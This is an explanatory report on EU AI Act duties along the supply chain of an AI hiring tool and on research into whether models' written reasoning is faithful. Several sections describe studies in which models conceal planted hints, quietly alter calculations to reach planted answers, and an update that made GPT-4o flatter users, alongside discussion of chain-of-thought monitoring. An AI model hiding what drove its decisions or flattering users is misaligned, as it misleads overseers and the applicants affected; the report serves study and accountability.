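Substantial modification is the hardest of these to judge. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets those requirements before it goes on sale. Providers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves.

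Schnurr describes a case close to C's. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then feeds in performance reviews and attendance data, uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

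Smaller changes are less clear. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Any of these could change who gets rejected and why. In Schnurr's analysis, much depends on what the provider wrote in its original assessment, so the provider can choose strategically how broadly to write it.

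If B's assessment covers future updates to A's model, an update within the planned limits won't trigger a new assessment, even if it makes the reasons on the recruiter's screen less faithful. Article 13 gives C some protection by requiring B to list these pre-determined changes in the instructions, so C can ask B what it will retest after each one.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission's guidelines could treat a change as affecting compliance if it significantly affects a system's interpretability. This would give B a legal reason to check its explanations after every round of fine-tuning. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, whose project had support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Its concern about burdens on industry is therefore unsurprising, but this suggestion would add to them. As of June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines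 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### What the earlier companies still owe

When C becomes the provider, B stops being the provider of that specific system, but it can't simply walk away. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, spells out B's remaining duties in more detail than before. B must cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, the technical access that C could reasonably expect, and other assistance. Where relevant, this includes:

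- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted access for testing and validation.

If B knows that the tool's written reasons often leave out what affected the score, it has to tell C, because that is a known failure mode.

A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The developer of a general-purpose assistant might say this in its terms of use. An employer that ignored those terms and used the assistant to rank applicants would become a provider with no right to the developer's help. It seems fair to spare a developer from supporting a use it has ruled out, but the employer, which probably wouldn't realise it had become a provider, would get no warning of how the system fails.

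A sold B a model, and B built its own system around it, so A was never the provider of a system that B took over. Article 25(4) governs their relationship instead. A and B must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that B needs to comply fully with the Act. This duty has no opt-out like the one for systems, so A can't avoid it by stating that its model is not for high-risk use.

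The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the supplies this duty covers. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials had agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final regulation made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

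The Act doesn't prescribe any term about explanations for the agreement, and B may not think to ask for one. B would want A to state how it tested the model's explanations and on which version, to give notice of updates, and to allow enough access for B to repeat the test. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help customers with little bargaining power, but they would be voluntary.

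Open-source suppliers are exempt, so somebody who publishes a free tool for extracting text from CVs owes B no written agreement. This exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so A remains bound even if it releases its weights publicly. However, Article 53 excuses the developers of most open-source models from supplying the Annex XII documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A might therefore owe B an agreement about information but not the standard set of documents, which is a little odd. The Act also leaves unclear how A could reach an agreement with thousands of companies that download its model without contacting it, although a licence might be enough.

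B can't rely on the open-source exemption to avoid its own duties. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption doesn't cover systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk.

### Does fine-tuning make B a model provider?

B is already the provider of a high-risk system. By fine-tuning A's model, it could also become the provider of a new general-purpose AI model and have to prepare its own documentation under Article 53. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. Its duties as a model provider then cover only the modification.

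Suppose A used 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. B fine-tunes all of them on 100 million tokens, or word fragments. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be 100,000 job applications. A standard estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

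A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the threshold is about 80,000 times the compute B used. To reach it, B would have to fine-tune the model on about 8 trillion tokens, or 8 billion applications. If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is about 800 times what B used.

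Compute has advantages as a legal test. A company can calculate it before starting work, and an authority can check it afterwards. The test also spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model whose general abilities they have barely changed.

Training compute is a poor guide to changes in explanations, though, because it measures how much training took place, not what the model learned. B could spend 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on correcting the model's spelling, or the same number on training it with recruiters' decisions that penalise employment gaps but give another reason. Only the second would be likely to produce the false reason in D's case. C can also change what the tool writes by editing its system prompt, which requires no training. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) similarly lists fine-tuning among the techniques that can quickly make a regulatory measure a poor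 proxy for risk.

The threshold matters little for B, which must give C correct instructions however lightly it fine-tuned the model. It matters more if there is another company between A and B. Suppose a specialist firm fine-tunes A's model on HR documents and sells the result to B. A's documents describe the model before that change, and the specialist doesn't have to produce Article 53 documents of its own because its fine-tuning is far below the threshold. B is protected by the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, because the specialist supplies an AI model for a high-risk system. B should use that agreement to find out what the specialist changed and which of A's tests it repeated.

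### When the duties begin

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had still published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

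| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53, for new general-purpose models; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, with a grace period to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of existing systems; formally, Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products |

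It is unclear when D can rely on Article 86. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But D has a right under Article 86 only if C used a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. D could argue that Annex III already lists hiring tools, regardless of when that provision takes effect.

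Article 111(2) seems to defeat that reply. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its providers and deployers only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers a hiring tool on sale in 2026, so Article 86 should have no practical effect for applicants like D until 2 December 2027. No provision states this outright, and a court could read the text differently.

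Some applicants will have to wait even longer. Under the amending regulation's recitals, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If B launches its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it could still sell the tool to new employers in 2029, and their applicants would have no right under Article 86. This gives B a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the tool's explanations more faithful. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers like C. In the meantime, D has to rely on other law, chiefly data protection law.

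## What the developer of the foundation model has to disclose

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a foundation model to give documentation to companies that build on the model. The EU began enforcing this requirement in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 86, which will entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI, has not yet taken effect.

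### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. It was meant to be a page or two long, and the main idea was to break test results down by group, so that the buyer of a smile detector, for instance, could see whether it made more mistakes with older men than with younger women. (People now also use the name for a US rule about clinical software.)

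This works well for a model with one use. A foundation model has thousands of possible uses, and A can't report error rates for all of them. Developers have turned instead to system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 in 2023 ran to about 60 pages, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 in 2025 to about 120. Much of the added material covers dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. This information is important to the public, but it doesn't help B check whether the model's statements about job applicants are true.

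Long documents can also leave out basic information about a model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that six of the 13 developers they scored disclosed none of the information the index covers about the model itself, such as its size, architecture and the other models it derives from. Several of the six publish model cards or technical reports.

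### What the EU form gives B

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out Article 53's requirements as a form that A can fill in. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 53 in some other way. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

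Each field of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes showing whether the answer goes to the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers like B. The table compares the fields with what B would need to explain its tool honestly.

| What B needs from A | Why B needs it | What the form gives B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version, and any earlier model it derives from | To know which test results apply | Both |
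| Intended or prohibited uses | To know whether A supports use in hiring | One or the other |
| What the training data contains | To trace a habit such as marking down employment gaps | Data types, broad sources and cleaning methods, but not the subjects or regions covered |
| How A looked for bias in that data | To know what to test again | Nothing; authorities only |
| What A trained the model to optimise for | A model trained to please readers may write persuasive reasons instead of true ones | Nothing; authorities only |
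| Test results, including failures | To warn C about known weaknesses | No field |
| How faithful the model's explanations are, with the test, version and date | To describe the reasons on the recruiter's screen correctly | No field |
| Whether B receives the model's full reasoning or a summary | To know what its own tests can detect | No field |

The form best covers the facts that B needs to install the model. The bias field is the odd part for honest explanations. A may write up to 400 words on how it screened out unsuitable sources and up to 200 on how it looked for biases. The authorities can ask for both, but B, which is about to build a hiring tool on the model, has no automatic right to either.

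B can ask for more, though. Signatories must provide further information, normally within 14 days, if B needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. B could use this to request faithfulness results. A could refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, and it may have no results to share, since the code doesn't oblige it to run a test it has never run. Learning that no results exist would still be useful to B, because it would know it had to run the test itself.

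Signatories must also update the form when the model changes and keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. If D's case reaches a court in 2030, somebody should still be able to find out what A told B about the version in use.

Whoever receives information from the form must protect A's trade secrets and confidential business information, so B could learn of a limitation that is directly relevant to D's score and not be free to tell C. B should ask A for a statement of limitations that B may repeat to its own customers.

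### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of what developers make public. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started it in 2023. The 2025 edition, the third, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

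The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the 17-point fall came from the researchers making the test harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. But some of the fall does reflect growing secrecy. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts Meta's score at 31, down from 60.

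For a firm in B's position, the details matter more than the average:

- **Instructions and rules of use are easy to find.** All 13 companies publish terms of use, a change log, and the uses they allow and forbid.
- **Test results are common but hard to check.** Twelve companies publish tests of what their models can do, but only two release the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None discloses how far the test questions overlap with the training data, so B can't tell a capable model from one that has seen the answers.
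- **Results about risks are rarer.** Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.
- **Versions are hard to track.** Six companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, have no published system for numbering and retiring versions. Their customers may not know which version they are using.
- **Training data is the most obscure.** On the properties of their data, such as its size and the subjects it covers, the companies earned 15% of the available points on average.

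None of the 100 indicators covers whether a model's explanations are faithful. The closest one covers whether end users can see the text a model writes before it answers. A developer could therefore score 100 without ever testing whether that text can be trusted.

The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information than consumers do because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. This is encouraging for B, but the pattern rests on very few companies. Amazon, which they also class as selling to businesses, scored only 39. The index covers only public information, so B may get more if it has a contract and some bargaining power.

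Information also fails to get from deployers back to developers. IBM and Writer, for example, disclosed that they lack data from deployers about how people use their models. The index gives companies credit for such admissions if they name the party that holds the missing facts. The same rule seems sensible for explanations, because telling C that B has the answer is more useful than leaving the field blank.

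### How often the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers have filled part of the gap by planting hints in prompts and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known results. It used six kinds of hint and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. When a note with the hint suggested that the model had obtained the answer without permission, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. The omissions don't seem to be due to brevity, since reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

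*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), a larger study published in January 2026, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2% of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

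The 20.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's figures because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. A model that rejects a bad hint without mentioning it has done nothing wrong, but it lowers this score. The study also detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "verified", which can miss a paraphrase or count an unrelated use. It searched the models' responses, so where a developer hides the reasoning, a low figure may partly reflect that choice.

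Mehta then asked the models directly whether they had noticed a hint. They said yes 99.4% of the time, which Mehta takes as evidence that they see the hints and choose not to report them. The result doesn't establish this, because the question and its hint were still in the model's context when Mehta asked, so the model could have found the hint by rereading. Models also tend to agree that a hint exists. In 220 separate trials, Mehta told them to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported one 68.2% of the time.

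A better prompt may not solve the problem. Instructing the models to report hints produced mentions in 100% of the main trials, but in follow-up tests it also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models 23.7 points more likely to follow the bad hints. If B told its tool to list everything that influenced a score, the list would probably get longer but not more reliable.

When a hint said that a user who is usually right preferred a certain answer, the models followed it 45.5% of the time, more than any other kind of hint. In hiring, the equivalent would be a note in D's file from an earlier reviewer.

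### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an omission may be mere incompleteness, supported their argument with experiments in December 2025. They first reproduced the discouraging result on three small open models, where at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. They then put the failures through two other tests. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and the other makes the model unlearn one step of its reasoning. The reasoning passes if the answer changes, because that means it influenced the answer. Many of the failures passed, more than half of them for some models. The written reasoning also carried part of the hint's influence on the answer even when it never mentioned the hint.

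They also asked what happens if the model gets several attempts. Suppose the hint changes the answer in *n* samples and the reasoning mentions it in *c* of them. The chance that at least one of *k* samples drawn from these mentions the hint is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 samples out of 20 mention the hint, one draw finds a mention 10% of the time and ten draws find one 76% of the time. For one model and one kind of hint, the measured figure came close to 90% with 16 draws. The other two models stayed below 50% on the same hint, and for hints in the form of metadata or visual markers, extra draws hardly helped.

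This is good evidence against the view that a chain of thought is only decoration. It is less useful to D, who gets one explanation, not the best of 16. But it suggests an easy check for B, which could have the tool explain the same score many times and read every version. If three out of 20 mention an employment gap, B can test whether the gap affects the score by changing the application and scoring it again. The check will miss any influence that none of the explanations mention.

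Developers could also try to train for faithfulness. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding models when their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour across many inputs, which is closer to what D needs than rewarding them for mentioning hints. They also note that training for consistency has sometimes made models more sycophantic. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who train on the hint test may get models that are good at mentioning hints but no better at reporting anything else.

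### What A can truthfully claim

On this evidence, A can't honestly write that the displayed reasoning "shows how the model reached its answer". Nor would it be right to call the reasoning meaningless. A can say that the model wrote the text before answering and that the text often affects the answer. Anything stronger needs a number, and the number needs its conditions. A defensible entry in A's model card might read:

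> In May we planted six kinds of hint in test questions given to version 3.2. The hints changed 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 400 of them, so the reasoning can leave out factors that decided an answer. We have not tested versions that customers have fine-tuned.

B could repeat this to C without misleading anyone, since it includes the version and what A did not test. But the 40% rate covers only the hints that A planted, so it does not mean that 40% of the reasons on the recruiter's screen are true. The rate is only a reason to check the sentence about D's leadership experience.

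### When the developer hides the reasoning

B may not receive the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, also returned summaries, which a separate model wrote. DeepSeek R1 displayed its full reasoning, and any company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read everything the model writes.

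OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the model's reasoning from users. The reasoning may contain text that the company wouldn't want users to see, and competitors could learn from it. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if the model writes freely. If customers could read the raw text, the company would be under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look respectable, and the model might then learn to leave the bad parts out. On this argument, hiding the reasoning from customers helps keep it honest for OpenAI, which can still read it.

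The argument is plausible, but a summary gives B less information than the raw reasoning. Suppose the raw reasoning on D's application includes the sentence "the two-year gap is a concern", but the reason on the screen is about leadership. B could catch the mismatch by comparing the raw text with the displayed reason, but may never see that sentence if it only gets a summary.

Summaries also spoil the hint test. Suppose B plants hints and finds that 30% of the summaries mention them. The model might have mentioned the hint 30% of the time, with a summariser that kept every mention. Or it might have done so 60% of the time, with a summariser that dropped half of them:

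0.30 × 1.00 = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

B can't tell these apart, and they call for different remedies. B also can't replace the reasoning with three dots, because it doesn't control that text. It can still edit D's application and score it again, but that shows what affects the score, not whether the model wrote it down.

Only A has both the raw reasoning and the summaries, so A should run the hint test on both and publish the two rates. This would reveal no trade secrets and would not pressure A to make the raw reasoning look good. A could also let B read the raw reasoning for a sample of test applications under a confidentiality agreement. They could include these terms in the written agreement that Article 25(4) will require between them. Until then, if B displays a summary, it should describe it as one.

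### What deployers may tell the model to hide or deny

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these limit what B and C can make the model do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguishes root-level rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can change, from defaults that deployers or users can override. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026.

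Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's spec both allow a good deal of confidentiality. A deployer can have the model keep the system prompt secret. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can also use another name and decline to reveal which company's model the product uses. OpenAI's spec treats the hidden chain of thought as confidential. Under that spec, refusing to reveal confidential information isn't deception as long as the model is open about refusing.

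Anthropic's constitution limits what Claude may deny. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should not deny being Claude or suggest that it is some other model. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie, so it should not follow an instruction to say that it has no hidden instructions. OpenAI's spec is more flexible on paper because its rule against misleading users is a default that deployers can adjust, although OpenAI's usage policies separately restrict what deployers may do.

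The difference between refusing to answer and denying matters in practice. Suppose the recruiter asks the tool whether it marks applicants down for employment gaps. If the tool replies that it can't discuss its instructions, C knows there is something to ask B about, but if it replies "no", C will probably stop looking.

These rules help D only indirectly, because they govern the model's output to its user, and D never interacts with the tool. The recruiter may not be able to question it either, if the product shows a score and three sentences but has no text box, and the rules don't require B to add one.

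A published rule also doesn't prove that a model follows it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's reasoning should reflect the true reasons for what it does, as D would want, but only tests can show how often it does. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' own rules, gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI's spec barred its models from flattering users, but in April 2025 an update that added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The rule had not changed, so a customer who relied on the spec would have had no warning.

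## Testing whether explanations survive fine-tuning, compression and hand-offs between suppliers

A's published test results describe its base model, but the recruiter at C uses a version that B has fine-tuned and that somebody has probably compressed to save money. B's tool may also take in ratings from other companies' software. Any of these steps can change how well the reasons shown to the recruiter match what affected the score.

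### Fine-tuning on answers alone

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) compared models' explanations before and after fine-tuning. They used Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fine-tuned copies of each on American medical exam questions, common-sense reading questions or school maths problems. Then they tested the copies on all three datasets and on a fourth, from Indian medical exams. Only the maths training examples included reasoning; the others gave just the answers.

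Their tests check whether the chain of thought affects the answer. All three are adapted from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

- Cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the missing steps probably made no difference.
- Replace the later steps with dots. If the answer stays the same, the content of those steps didn't matter.
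- Reword the later steps but keep their meaning. Here an unchanged answer is a good sign, because it suggests that the model relied on the argument and not on the exact wording.

Faithfulness fell on average across the four datasets, though the paper shows the fall in charts and gives no single figure for it. The fall was clear in Llama-3-8B and minimal in the two OpenAI models. Llama copies trained on medical or common-sense questions were mostly less faithful than those trained on maths examples, which included worked steps.

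Some of the damage is easy to see. In one maths problem, a trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells it at $30 a bag and makes a $400 profit. The original Llama correctly calculated a profit of $8 a bag and so 50 bags sold. A fine-tuned copy left out the transport cost, got 40 bags, switched to 29, and then repeatedly wrote "He must have sold 29 bags". On a medical question, another copy repeated much the same sentence about eye pain and blurry vision for ten steps before naming a diagnosis. The original model had named the same diagnosis, but only after arguing for a different one. Because the base model's reasoning was also unreliable, B has to compare its tool with the base model instead of assuming that the base model was sound.

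Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models suffer less because they need smaller changes to learn a new task. This is plausible, but Llama differed from the other two models in more than size. The researchers had compressed it to 4 bits per number and fine-tuned it by training a small set of added weights, whereas they fine-tuned the OpenAI models through OpenAI's service. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) does report that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of post-training (the training that comes after a model's initial training on text). A larger model is probably the safer choice for B, but B is still responsible for testing it.

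The tool's reasoning could also pass all three tests and still mislead D by omitting a factor. Suppose the reasoning about leadership experience does affect the score, but so does the employment gap, which the reasoning never mentions.

### The kind of training matters

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot tested the model OLMo-3 with planted hints at four successive stages of its training, using versions its developer had published. Dhoot picked 100 multiple-choice questions that the model could usually answer, hid a wrong answer key in each question's metadata, and ran every question 20 times at each stage. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning hid the hint's influence.

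| Stage | What the model learns from | How often it followed the hint | How often it then hid the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of text | About 1 run in 10 | Most often of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Nearly twice as often | 43% |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Slightly less often | Over 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Least often | About as often as after preference training |

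The pretrained model's bad result is mostly an artefact, because in 85% of the runs counted as hiding the hint, the text rambled for pages without engaging with the metadata. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often pointed out that the answer key contradicted its own working and then gave the key's answer anyway, which was an honest account of what happened. After preference training, the model stopped voicing this doubt. In 42% of the cases that Dhoot examined for this pattern, it silently changed a constant or dropped a minus sign to make the calculation produce the planted answer. In 63%, it redefined the question's assumptions to justify that answer, and in some cases it did both.

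B might well use preference training. It could show recruiters two written reasons for a score and train the tool to write the kind they prefer. The recruiters can't see which reason is faithful, so they would probably choose the more plausible one.

Dhoot's experiment doesn't prove that this would happen. It covers one family of models and one simple kind of hint, although a smaller run on another set of questions gave similar results. It does show that explanations can improve at one stage of training and get worse at the next. It also shows that the rates of following a hint and hiding it can change in opposite directions, so B should measure both.

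### When the reasoning disappears

B's old applications and verdicts contain no step-by-step reasoning, because the recruiters didn't write any. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied how this kind of data affects models that normally reason before answering.

They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions with answers and short explanations, but left the space for the model's own reasoning empty. A model learns to imitate its examples during fine-tuning, so if that space is always empty, the model learns to leave it empty.

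The share of chemistry answers with complete reasoning fell to 0% in two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. In a third, Llama-R1-8B, the share also fell to 0% with the default data format, but it was 71% when the researchers marked the empty place with a pair of tags. In the fourth, Olmo-3-7B, the share ended at around 60%, mostly because the reasoning broke off partway through.

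The effect also spread to subjects outside the training data. On maths problems, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B gave complete reasoning only 60% of the time. Fine-tuning had apparently made it less likely to reason but no worse at reasoning, since its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% when it did reason.

B could easily miss this failure. It would naturally check whether the tool's scores agree with the recruiters' verdicts, and that agreement could improve even as the reasoning disappeared. If the screen still had to show reasons, the model would write them after choosing a score, and B would have no earlier reasoning to compare them with.

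An easy remedy called loss masking excludes the empty reasoning section from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to leave it blank. This kept much more of the reasoning in three of the four models, though by no means all of it. In Llama-R1-8B, 54% to 62% of the chemistry answers had complete reasoning, depending on how much the researchers masked.

Another remedy is to have a stronger model write the missing reasoning and train on that. This worked well for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B, but in Olmo-3-7B complete reasoning on maths problems fell to 22%. The remedy also seems a bad idea for hiring. A stronger model can often find the correct derivation for a chemistry question, but a recruiter's reason for rejecting somebody in 2023 may be unrecoverable. A model asked to supply one would probably write something respectable, such as "limited experience of leading a team". B would then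 be training its tool to give plausible reasons for verdicts that had other causes.

Twist and colleagues measure only whether reasoning is present and complete, and reasoning can be both without being faithful. B should still check this first, because faithfulness can't be tested when the reasoning is missing.

### Shorter reasoning and less predictable answers

Longer reasoning makes a model more expensive to run, so companies also train models to reason more briefly. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three small open models this way, and compared each trained model with its original version.

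Their test of faithfulness is close to what D needs. An observer, in this case another AI model, sees one case and the model's answer to it, and has to predict the model's answer to a similar case. Then the observer tries again after reading the model's reasoning for the original case. If the reasoning reports what the model relies on, the second prediction should be better. The score is

(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

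If an observer predicts correctly 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, for a score of 30%. Six of the seven datasets involve judgements about a person, including one about whether an employee will leave.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Most of the loss came from models answering the same question less consistently, since no explanation can help an observer predict an answer that changes from one run to the next. Shorter reasoning did not always lower faithfulness. With one method, Olmo-3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its faithfulness score dropped from 38.4% to around 21%, but in another setting the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

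In one of the datasets, the model has to say which patients have diabetes. Before the training, Olmo-3-7B answered yes for every patient whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and in its reasoning it named blood sugar as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it answered yes in about half of the runs for patients whose blood sugar was between the normal and diabetic ranges, and in a quarter of the runs for patients with normal blood sugar. In its reasoning, it still presented raised blood sugar as the main risk factor. The faithfulness score on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

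The equivalent for D would be a tool that always gives "limited experience of leading a team" as its reason but scores the same application 41 on Monday and 63 on Tuesday, an inconsistency that nobody could detect by reading one explanation.

The same models did much better on a test with planted cues, such as a user's known opinion or a claim about what most doctors believe. They acknowledged the cue about as often as before, except where the training had drastically shortened their reasoning. A model can therefore pass this kind of test while its explanations become less useful for predicting what it will do, so B should check both whether the model acknowledges cues and whether its explanations predict its behavior.

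### Compression

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less hardware and costs less to run. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, but only about 35 at 4 bits. A, B or a hosting company might quantize the model, and C would probably not hear about it.

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measured how compression affects self-explanations. They used three common methods to compress six open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) to 4 or 8 bits, then tested them on five datasets. The models produced written reasons and counterfactuals, which are minimally edited versions of the input that should change the model's answer. For D, a counterfactual might be the same application without the gap.

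On average, the losses from compression were small. The quality of the explanations fell by up to 4.4%, and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Faithfulness fell less in the larger models. No compression method was consistently best, and some compressed models explained their own outputs better than the original models did.

These are averages over many combinations of model and method, but B will use only one. The table gives the share of written reasons that passed a planted-bias test when the models checked health claims.

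| Model | Uncompressed | 4-bit, GPTQ method | 4-bit, bitsandbytes method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 84.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 94.3% | 49.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama3, 70 billion | 90.9% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost almost half its score with one compression method and none with the other. The damaged copy may have been faulty, but Wang and colleagues chose models with compressed versions already available, so B could have picked the same one. This copy scored better than the original on their other measure of faithfulness, which compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the problem.

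The researchers also asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and they rated the compressed models' explanations up to 8.5% lower. This part of the study covered one dataset and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and it measured plausibility, not faithfulness. If the tool's reasons are wrong, a recruiter may be better off finding them a bit less convincing.

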